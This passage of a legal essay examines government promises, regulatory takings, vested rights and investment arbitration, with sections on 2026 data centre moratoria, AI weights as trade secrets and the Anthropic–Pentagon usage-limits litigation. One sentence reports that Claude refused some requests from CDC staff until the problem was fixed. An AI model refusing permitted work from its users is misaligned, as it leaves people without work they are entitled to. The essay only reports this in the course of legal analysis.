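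In 1989 Congress largely ended the practice. Institutions that had met the capital rules on paper no longer did, and regulators seized two of the three that brought the case. Seven justices held that the government owed damages, though they disagreed about why. Justice David Souter, in the lead opinion, reasoned that the regulators had promised to bear the loss if Congress changed the rules, not that Congress would leave them alone. Congress could therefore apply the 1989 law to everyone, including the plaintiffs, but the government had to pay for breaking its promise. Working out the damages took years. Glendale Federal, one of the plaintiffs, first won about $909 million but ended up with about $381 million.

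Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought Souter had severely weakened the older unmistakability doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts won't find that a government has given up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless it did so in unmistakable terms. Souter answered that paying these damages wouldn't stop Congress from regulating, so the doctrine didn't apply. Justice Scalia would have applied it, but he thought the promises were clear enough, since a concession on capital rules would have been worth almost nothing if the government could withdraw it the next day without paying damages.

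Courts have good reasons to demand unmistakable promises. Governments sign many contracts, and almost any new law makes some of them less valuable. If judges were quick to find implied guarantees, a tax rise or a safety rule could lead to unbudgeted claims, and officials could bind their successors by accident. Clear wording at least lets legislators see what they are giving up, and a company that wants protection can ask and pay for it. The doctrine does favour people with good lawyers, though, since a bank will know to ask for the right words and the joiner on the workshop street probably won't.

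### How much a government should be able to promise

The savings and loan deals are a good argument for binding governments to their contracts. The regulators were short of cash, so they offered promises in place of some of the money, and few investors would have taken on an insolvent lender for a promise that Congress could cancel without compensation. People who lend to a state for 30 years or build it a power station also need to trust it. If they can't, they will stay away or charge more, and taxpayers will cover the difference. Later governments also benefit when the state keeps its promises, because they will want to borrow and sign contracts of their own. Souter similarly warned that letting the government out of its promises would damage its ability to make contracts.

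On the other side, most Chicagoans who vote in 2060 will be bound by a parking lease they had no say in. Their right to choose a government is worth less if an earlier one has sold off many of the choices. Officials who sign a long contract get the money now, while their successors live with the restrictions, so they are tempted to sell too much for too little. Chicago's inspector general estimated in 2009 that the city had received about $974 million less for the meters than they were worth to it. In Georgia, many of the legislators who approved the Yazoo land sale had been bribed. If a temporary constitution let delegates serving for a year sign away resources in space for centuries, the people bound by those contracts would have good reason to object.

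Both arguments have merit, and they conflict less than they seem to, because lenders mainly need their money back while voters mainly need to be able to change the law. A clear promise to pay, with a limit on its length and cost, serves both reasonably well. Investors don't need a promise that no future government will regulate lotteries or pollution, and voters have good reason to refuse it. Chicago's lease is harder to judge because the council kept its power to build bus lanes, but 75 years is a long time to have to pay for using it. Foreign investors sometimes have further claims under investment treaties, which can increase what a government owes.

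### Limits on military AI in a contract

A contract can also contain limits based on moral values. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with the AI company Anthropic over such limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The agencies' terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

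In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

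Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, and a few days later he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The department had also come to rely on Claude, and the orders allowed it up to six months to replace the model.

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In that order, Lin (2026) noted that the department was free to stop using Claude and switch to other providers by lawful means. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a statute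 meant to prevent sabotage. She set aside the designation made under that statute and barred the agencies responsible from enforcing the wider bans, but left the government free to end its contracts lawfully.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. The majority wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a company's good intentions don't matter (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

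That exclusion remains in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

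Anthropic's claims concerned free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the statutes, not breach of contract, so the dispute doesn't test *Winstar*. But it does show how little a contract can do to protect a value when the customer can leave. Chicago can't easily get out of its parking lease, but the department's agreement with Anthropic was for two years and at most $200 million. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the department whichever model it bought, and could give the people it watched, who aren't parties to Anthropic's contract, a way to complain.

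A short contract suits an interim norm in some ways. Anthropic and the department could adjust the terms as they learned more, without waiting for Congress, and Anthropic did loosen them. But when one side can easily revise a limit, the other can press it hard to do so.

The appeals court majority thought elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to weigh the risks, writing that "It is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This resembles the case against the parking lease, and it has some force, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the company wasn't stopping the government from using someone else's model. Refusing to sell a product for certain purposes takes much less away from voters than leasing out their street parking for 75 years.

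Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, didn't think Congress had meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Losing one customer is an ordinary risk of insisting on a term, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have a strong reason not to propose such limits.

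A company could instead train its model to refuse certain tasks. The model then carries out the company's value choice without anyone going to court. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department objected to control through training too. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and that the department could test each new version first. The appeals court was more worried about new versions, because Anthropic decides how to train them and the department can't keep using an old one forever.

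## The case for paying owners when the rules change

The joiner on the workshop street has no contract with the council, and most people who build a business relying on a law have no contract with the government either. In the United States, their main protection is the last clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause binds towns and states as well as Congress. If the council seized the workshop to widen the road, it would have to pay the joiner. It is less clear what the council would owe if it let her keep the building but banned sawing there.

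### Why pay at all

Suppose the closure costs the joiner $200,000 and gives 400 households a quieter street. Without compensation, the joiner bears the whole cost of something the households enjoy. A levy of $500 per household would fund the compensation and spread the cost among them. The Supreme Court took this view in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), where it read the clause as barring the government from making a few people bear burdens that, in fairness, the whole public should bear.

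The same $500 is also a test of the policy. If the households wouldn't pay that much for the quiet, closing the workshop probably does more harm than good, and a council that had to pay the money would notice. David Lucas, a developer, paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned building on them. He won in the Supreme Court in 1992, and the state eventually bought the lots. It had been willing to keep them empty at Lucas's expense, but once the expense was its own, it sold them to a builder.

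Neither argument supports paying owners in every case. Even Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the 1922 decision that first treated a regulation as a taking, conceded that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every loss of value caused by a new law. Owners also keep most of the gains when a public decision makes their land more valuable, and under a strict version of the fairness argument they would have to give those gains back.

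The discipline argument works only if officials mind spending public money, and the legal scholar Daryl Levinson has objected that they mainly mind losing votes. Having to pay can also make a government too cautious. A county that closed a polluting plant would owe the owner the full loss, but the benefit would go to residents' health rather than the county's budget. Economists add that owners who expect compensation build too much. American courts require payment for seizures and the most drastic restrictions, but leave owners to bear most other losses.

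### What a court asks

A court first asks whether the owner has any property for the government to take. Land and buildings easily qualify, but a hope of getting a permit usually doesn't. This step can end a case. In October 2026 a federal court largely dismissed a suit by the developer DC BLOX over Nashville's pause on data centre permits, as Akers reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, one reason was that the company had been inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed. DC BLOX can sue again.

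If there is property, the court asks whether the government has physically seized or occupied it. Even a trivial intrusion automatically counts as a taking. New York once made landlords accept a cable company's equipment, which took up about one and a half cubic feet of a building's exterior, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking. The automatic rule long covered only permanent occupations, but *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended it to a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made exceptions for intrusions such as safety inspections required as a condition of a licence.

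Even when nobody has seized anything, an owner can win automatically by showing that the rule wiped out all economically beneficial use of the land, as Lucas did. The state avoids paying only if its property or nuisance law already forbade the use, for example because a neighbour could have sued to stop it. The majority in *Lucas* admitted that an owner who loses 95 percent may get nothing, while one who loses everything is paid in full.

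Everyone else has to rely on the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which Justia's *When Property is Taken* sets out:

1. How much has the rule cost the owner?
2. How far has it upset reasonable expectations on which the owner invested?
3. What is the character of the government's action? An invasion looks more like a taking than a programme that adjusts burdens and benefits across the economy.

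New York had refused to let the Penn Central company put a 53-storey office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. Owners seldom win at this stage, and the company lost its case because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station and the city let it transfer its unused building rights to other sites.

The second factor concerns reliance, and it is circular in the same way as reliance on precedent. In practice, judges look for signs that the rules might change. The Court upheld a law that charged employers for leaving a shared pension plan, because they should have known that Congress might tighten the scheme. It struck down a law that made a company pay for miners' health care although the company had left coal mining in 1965, before the industry promised lifetime benefits. But a warning doesn't decide a case by itself. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) the Court held that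 people who buy land after a restriction takes effect can still challenge it.

### Which parcel counts as the whole

The first *Penn Central* factor depends on what the owner lost as a fraction of what the owner had. That fraction depends heavily on the value used for what the owner had, as land prices from Hill County, Texas, illustrate. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), from a developer's lawsuit over a data centre site, states that the county's appraisers valued most of the land at $7,100 an acre, while the developer had agreed to pay about $100,000.

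Suppose a farmer there owns 1,000 acres, a developer offers her $100,000 an acre for 20 of them, and the county then permanently bans data centres.

| Property the court considers | Value before | Value after | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 acres | $2,000,000 | $142,000 | $1,858,000 | 93% |
| The whole farm | $8,958,000 | $7,100,000 | $1,858,000 | 21% |

She loses the same amount of money either way. If the loss counts as 21 percent, she has almost no chance of compensation. If it counts as 93 percent, she has a serious argument under *Penn Central*, though not under *Lucas*, because she can still grow crops. Her lawyer might even argue that the property is the right to build a data centre on those 20 acres, in which case she has lost all of it.

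That last move worked in the 1922 case. Pennsylvania had banned coal mining that would make houses sink. Holmes reasoned that a right to coal is in practice a right to mine it, so the law had destroyed what the coal company owned. In 1987 the Court upheld a very similar Pennsylvania law. It saw a stronger public interest this time, and it measured the loss against all the coal the companies had, of which they had to leave less than 2 percent in the ground.

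*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) is the Court's fullest attempt at an answer. A family owned two small adjoining lots and wanted to sell one and build on the other, but local rules treated them as a single lot. The family lost, and judges are now supposed to consider how state and local law treat the land, its physical characteristics, and how the restriction affects the value of the owner's other land. The test is sensible enough, but a county attorney can't use it to tell the commissioners in advance what a ban would cost.

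### A ban that is meant to end

Interim norms often take the form of a moratorium, a temporary ban while officials work out a permanent rule. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), moratoria had stopped landowners from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land for that period, so *Lucas* entitled them to compensation. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that the loss had to be measured over the whole life of the property, including the years after the ban, when the land would regain its value. It also worried that planners would rush their decisions if they had to pay for every moratorium, and that owners would rush to build before the new rules arrived. But it added that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism.

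If the Texas farmer's buyer would still pay $2 million after a one-year ban, the delay costs her about $148,000 at 8 percent interest. That is 7 percent of the value of the 20 acres and less than 2 percent of the farm's value, and she can farm in the meantime. On these figures, a council can take a year to think without costing the owner much.

The Supreme Court held in 1987 that if a rule amounted to a taking, the government still owes compensation for the time it was in force, even after repealing it. A short pause can also do permanent damage to a project with a deadline, so *Tahoe-Sierra*'s assumption that value comes back won't hold for everyone. RCM Hill, for example, needed a place in a one-time planning round run by the Texas grid operator. By 10 July it had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. Missing the round would have set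 the project back by a year or more, and the company alleged that tenants and lenders had already lost interest.

### When the right to build vests

A vested right can spare an owner these tests, but whether the potter or the upholsterer would have one depends on the state. The law firm Vorys explains in *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* that a complete permit application is enough in some states. Others require the owner to have an approval and to have spent substantially in good-faith reliance on it.

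The difference matters a lot for data centres, since developers spend heavily on land, power and engineering before construction begins. North Carolina's legislature cited this kind of early spending as its reason for protecting owners, in findings that a town code on Zoneomics repeats. Approval typically comes after a significant investment, so landowners need some certainty before then. The late rule is hard on an honest developer who has spent years preparing to apply.

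But early vesting is easy to exploit. If filing an application is enough to secure the current rules, people can rush to file when a council announces a review, and the old rules may end up covering most of the projects the council was worried about. Late vesting at least requires people to have put real money at risk after the government approved their project.

### Data centres in 2026

American towns and counties faced these issues in 2026, when residents objected to data centres that companies were building for AI. In July, New York's governor ordered a one-year halt to discretionary environmental permits for data centres expected to draw more than 50 megawatts, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Many local governments had already adopted pauses.

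Hill County's commissioners voted three to two on 12 May for a moratorium of up to a year. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the county attorney had warned them they risked a lawsuit and said he didn't believe they had the legal authority. RCM Hill sued for $100 million on 27 May. It had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project, and had a letter from Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official, confirming that the county had no zoning and required no building permit. Goldenstein recounts that the commissioners unanimously dropped the moratorium on 4 June and adopted a checklist for developers instead.

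The county had hoped for a quick dismissal after its reversal, but a week later the company still hadn't agreed to one, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). RCM Hill eventually dropped the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 towards its legal fees (KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*). Brassell said the outcome still felt like a loss in many ways, though the fight had revealed several projects the county hadn't known about.

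The company's takings claim looks like the weaker part of its case. It had contracts to buy the land for more than $80 million but hadn't yet paid, and the ban was due to end within a year. Its better argument was that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no power to block development. It could have won on that argument without having relied on anything, so the dispute doesn't clearly show reliance defeating a temporary rule.

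Chatham County, North Carolina, is a better test. On 11 February the county adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres to study their effects on water, energy and infrastructure, according to its *Data Center Moratorium* page. Eco TIP West claims in its *Complaint* (2026) that it had by then spent over $11 million on a 750-megawatt data centre that would include cryptocurrency mining. The county had rezoned the site for heavy industry in 2018 to attract large employers. In October 2025 its planners confirmed in writing that data processing was a permitted use there, provided the site had public water and sewers.

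The company calls this document a permit, but the county titled it "Zoning Interpretation" and, in an addendum, "zoning compliance letter". The upholsterer had the same problem with less money at stake, since a letter from the planning office wouldn't have protected her. The company replied that the document met the statutory definition of a development permit and became binding because nobody appealed within 30 days. The $11 million is also less clear-cut, since the spending began around 2022, though the company says it had earlier permits and approvals too.

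The developer's project had prompted much of the argument, but a state judge later exempted the company from the ban, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Chatham could still enforce the ban against everyone else.

Laissle (2026) reports in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* that Forsyth County, also in North Carolina, rejected a proposed moratorium after its attorney warned of legal challenges. The town of Sanford and Lee County avoided one as a "legal quagmire" and updated their rules instead. Lawyers call it regulatory chill when a government drops a rule, or never adopts it, for fear of having to pay. The chill is far from total, since Michaels and Chen (2026) list moratoria in Apex, Wendell, Cary and Harnett County, all in the same state.

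A 2026 North Carolina law requires courts to make a local government pay the challenger's legal fees if it violates vested rights, and gives people three years instead of one to challenge many local rules (North Carolina Bar Association's *North Carolina’s 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use*). Supporters of the discipline case might welcome these changes, but they want governments to compare what owners would lose with what residents would gain, and a county that backs down because it can't afford a lawyer hasn't done so.

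### AI models as property

The same doctrines could protect the models that run in those buildings. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are difficult to patent and probably impossible to copyright, because no human wrote them. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points out that this often leaves AI companies with only trade secret law to protect them. A trade secret loses that protection when the public learns it, so a law that forces disclosure can destroy the property.

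The main authority is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, and the agency could use one company's data when it considered a rival's product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause. Disclosing data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality, would be a taking. After 1978 the law specified what the agency might disclose, so companies that applied had no reasonable expectation of greater confidentiality. The outcome depended on the government's promise, so regulators still working out their policy should be careful about promising confidentiality.

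Courts have only once struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled for tobacco companies against a Massachusetts law that required them to disclose their formulas. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure was a total loss of the kind in *Lucas*. The other would have applied the *Lucas* rule only to land, but thought the law failed the *Penn Central* test. With one precedent and no agreed reasoning, it is hard to predict how a court would treat a similar law for AI.

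xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to find out. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish general information about their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It covers models released since 2022, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes, so it applies to data that companies gathered before they had any such duty. xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it took trade secrets without payment and compelled speech.

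On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't shown its own data or methods to be unusually sensitive compared with its competitors' (Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief (Moreno (2026), *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July, California defended the law as a regulation of commercial speech (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

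The privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026), which supports California in the appeal, adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. That counts against a takings claim, although harm could appear later, because a rival might need time to use a leaked secret. The law also requires very little disclosure. A law that required detailed data recipes or safety test results would be a harder case.

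Musser suggests several options for regulators who want to ask companies for more information. They can decline to promise secrecy when companies submit information for a licence, as Congress did after 1978. Some scholars think this defeats any takings claim, while others object that the state can't make a company give up its property as a condition of a licence. Regulators can also set up arbitration to decide what a secret is worth. The Supreme Court approved such a system in *Monsanto*, and a court struck down the Massachusetts law partly because it had none. If a company sues anyway, regulators can argue that the disclosure protects public health or responds to an emergency, since courts have traditionally given states more room in those cases.

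He also suggests relying less on disclosure and more on standards for how models perform, such as numerical limits on unfairness. This would avoid the trade secret problem, but the regulator would have to choose a measure of fairness, which is a question of values. Computer scientists have proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no algorithm that predicts reoffending can satisfy several intuitive measures of fairness at once. The model would then apply the regulator's choice to every defendant. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recommend that regulators also define what entitlement a lab has to develop a model and when it begins. That seems wise for any licensing scheme whose designers expect it to change.

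A ban on selling access to a dangerous model would probably not be a taking. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, even those a dealer already owned, partly because he could still exhibit them and charge admission. In *Lucas*, the Court said that owners of things other than land should expect that new rules may sometimes make their property worthless. If the government copied the model's weights for its own use, the company would have a much better claim to compensation.

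### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies through what he calls a one-time 50 percent tax. He argues that the companies built their models from the books, code, art and conversation of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment, and that the wealth should therefore benefit everyone.

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that shares are private property and that taking half of them is confiscation, whatever it is called. Otherwise, he says, the government could take someone's house by calling it a one-time tax payable in land. He also thinks Sanders's reasoning would justify confiscating nearly anything, since cars and refrigerators depend on inherited knowledge too. If AI companies did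 use people's work illegally, he says, those people should sue for damages, because giving the stock to the government does nothing for them.

Somin is probably right about the law. Courts give legislatures a lot of room to tax, but this plan would transfer ownership and voting control of particular companies, which is close to the physical seizures that always require payment. Paying market value for half of those companies would defeat the purpose. His comparison with refrigerators is less convincing, because a model's developer copies the actual books and not just the general knowledge in them, though that is an argument for paying the writers. An ordinary tax on AI profits would raise public money at much less legal risk, but it wouldn't give the government a say in how the companies behave, which Sanders also wants.

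## Acquired rights and legitimate expectations in European and investment law

The Takings Clause binds only American governments, but international law also protects acquired rights. After the First World War, Poland took over land from Germany and tried to evict German farmers who held it under contracts with the Prussian state. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, advised that private rights acquired under the old law survive a change of sovereign, so Poland couldn't treat the farmers' contracts as void.

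A right to property doesn't include a right to customers. In 1931 Belgium made a state-controlled shipping company on the Congo river cut its rates sharply, and promised to cover the losses. Oscar Chinn, a British competitor, went out of business. Britain took up his case before an international court and lost in 1934, by six votes to five. The court thought that favourable business conditions are temporary and that nobody acquires a right to them.

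### What a prudent trader should expect

European Union law also protects some people who never acquired a right, if officials led them to expect something. Under the principle of legitimate expectations, a claimant needs precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised source. The assurances must be lawful, and a reasonable person must be able to believe them. A law being in force isn't an assurance that it will stay in force. The claim also fails if a prudent and well-informed trader should have foreseen the change, for example because the scheme's terms allowed for revision. The joiner's council had promised a review after three years, so she would find it hard to win such a claim.

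In 1979 Mr Mulder, a Dutch dairy farmer, accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. By the time he wanted to start again, farmers needed quotas based on how much they had produced in 1983, when he had produced nothing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that he couldn't expect the market to be as he had left it, but could expect not to be shut out of it for accepting a temporary offer. He later won damages for the years he was excluded.

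An overriding public interest can defeat even a legitimate expectation. In 1988 the European Commission suspended imports of Chilean apples while a company's cargo was at sea, although the rules required it to take account of goods in transit. The Court held the Commission liable. An importer of Japanese fish lost a similar argument in 1997. The Commission had banned the imports after its inspectors found serious hygiene problems in Japan, and the Court accepted that protecting public health justified applying the ban without a transition period.

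### Suing a state before arbitrators

Investment treaties go further than either doctrine by letting a foreign investor claim damages directly from a state. The claim is usually heard by three arbitrators, and each side chooses one of them. Many cases go through ICSID, a World Bank body whose awards other countries' courts are supposed to enforce. A domestic competitor with the same loss can't bring such a claim.

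Investors most often claim that the state denied them "fair and equitable treatment", a phrase that treaties seldom define. Arbitrators have generally read it to cover legitimate expectations. In 2003 a tribunal hearing a claim against Mexico thought an investor could expect a state to act unambiguously and with total transparency, a standard that few governments would meet. Later tribunals have mostly looked for a specific commitment, or for a change so drastic that it destroyed the basis of the investment.

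Arbitrators disagreed over Spain's cuts to its solar subsidies. In 2007 the government offered solar plants high fixed prices for their electricity, and investors built far more than it had planned for. With the electricity system more than €20 billion in debt, Spain reduced the payments and then, in 2013, replaced the fixed prices with payments meant to give investors what it considered a reasonable return. Spain has defended the cuts as necessary and proportionate, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025).

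The first tribunal to rule, in 2016, looked only at the early cuts and sided with Spain, which had made the investors no specific promise. Most later tribunals considered the 2013 reform and found that Spain had gone too far. One winner was NextEra, which had put about €750 million into two solar projects, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court confirms €290.6m ICSID award against Spain* (2025). The tribunal found that Spain had failed to protect NextEra's legitimate expectations (PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*).

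Spanish courts rejected similar complaints from domestic investors, reasoning that the law had only ever guaranteed a reasonable return. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice was also unsympathetic to complaints about Italy's cuts in payments to existing solar plants, observing that prudent operators could tell from Italian law that the scheme might change. Whether a plant's owner won could therefore depend on its nationality and on who heard the case.

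Investors who won claims against Spain have not necessarily been paid. By May 2026, investors had brought 52 claims and won 27, though Spain was still challenging several of the awards (Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026)). The companies counted 27 unpaid awards in October, worth about €1.75 billion (Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026)). Interest and legal costs bring the total above €2.3 billion (Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026)).

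Spain argues that EU law doesn't allow investors from one member state to take another to arbitration. A Swedish court accepted this and declared one award invalid. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying a €101 million award would be illegal state aid. A year later, the UK Supreme Court held that Spain couldn't use state immunity to stop British courts from registering that same award, although immunity might still protect particular state property (Devdiscourse's *UK Court Limits Sovereignty Clauses in Renewable Energy Dispute*). By October 2026 American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain (El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026), so Spain faces creditors abroad whom the Commission would forbid it to pay.

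In 2008 and 2009 Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variety, so that smokers wouldn't think "light" versions were safer, and required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the pack. Philip Morris had to withdraw more than half its varieties and claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected the whole claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

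Its reasoning resembles the EU's prudent trader test. Nobody had promised the company that packaging rules would stay the same, and a cigarette maker should expect them to get stricter as evidence of harm grows. The majority also gave Uruguay considerable room to judge which measures would protect health. One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented on the single-variety rule, which he thought arbitrary because it also banned varieties that misled nobody.

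Germany's nuclear exit is harder to classify because the government reversed itself twice. A 2002 law let each reactor produce a fixed amount of electricity before closing. In late 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average, but after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011 it cancelled the extension and set closing dates. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, claimed about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investors.

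Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 on the same law and held that parliament could cancel the extension without paying for the lost years. But the state owed some compensation for electricity that companies could still have produced under the 2002 law, and for money they had spent on their plants between October 2010 and March 2011, while the extension looked secure, that was wasted when it was cancelled. Repaying the wasted spending but not the profits the companies had hoped for is a narrow and fairly sensible way to protect reliance on a short-lived rule.

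Vattenfall dropped its arbitration in 2021, before the tribunal had ruled on the merits, when Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall got €1.4 billion of this and RWE got €880 million. RWE is a German company and couldn't have brought a claim under the treaty, so investment law can't account for the whole payment.

### Protection that outlasts the treaty

Most investment treaties have a survival clause, which protects existing investments for years after a state leaves. In the Energy Charter Treaty, this protection lasts 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, so investments made before then are protected until 2036.

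In 2014 Rockhopper, a British oil company, bought the rights to the Ombrina Mare field off Italy's Adriatic coast. After local protests, Italy banned new drilling within 12 nautical miles of the shore and refused the company permission to produce oil. Rockhopper began its claim in March 2017, more than a year after Italy had left the Energy Charter Treaty. In August 2022 the arbitrators unanimously awarded it €190 million plus interest (Legal Futures' *Third-party funder paid €26m for backing disputed arbitration award*). They reasoned that Italian law entitled the company to a concession once the project had passed its environmental assessment, so Italy had taken a right that Rockhopper already held, even though the field had never produced oil.

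An ICSID committee annulled Rockhopper's award against Italy on 2 June 2025 because one of the arbitrators had failed to make a required disclosure (Moneta 2025, *The Business Case for Procedural Integrity in Investor-State Arbitration*). Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment and collected €31 million. It has since started a new arbitration over the same field, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment*. Italy currently owes nothing under the old award, but it could lose the new case.

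The EU's own withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 28 June 2025, so the survival clause runs until 2045. The EU and 26 of its members have declared that the treaty's arbitration clause never applied between them. Most tribunals haven't accepted this, and even if they did, investors from outside the EU would keep their protection.

Defenders of these treaties point out that a solar plant is expensive to build but cheap to run. Before construction, the investor can walk away, so the government offers generous terms. Once the plant is built, the government can cut the price the owner receives, and the owner will keep selling because some income is better than none. As with government contracts, investors who can't trust the promise will stay away or charge more. Foreign investors have particular reason to worry, since they can't vote and may not trust the local courts.

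This is a good argument for holding Spain to at least part of its promise, because it advertised a price to get plants built and then changed it. The argument is weaker for Rockhopper, which hadn't developed the field, and it doesn't explain why protection should continue for 20 years after a country leaves the treaty. Studies differ on how much investment these treaties attract. Brazil attracted a lot of foreign capital for years without ratifying any traditional investment treaty.

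Critics make the same objection here as they do to Chicago's parking lease, that later voters pay for promises they never made. An Italian born on the day Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty will be old enough to vote before the treaty's protection for investors runs out. If a temporary constitution included a similar clause, investors could keep bringing claims under it long after the delegates had replaced the rest of the constitution. Paying people back for what they spent because of a specific promise, as the German court required, would address much of the defenders' concern and cost later voters less.

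### Older systems under the EU AI Act

The EU chose to protect existing products in the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, assess students or form part of medical devices. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

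One reason was that the technical standards on how companies should comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Products that reach the market before the rules apply get further protection. The dates now in force, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* sets out, are as follows:

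| Already on the market or in use | Before | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No compliance unless the design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No compliance unless the design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case |
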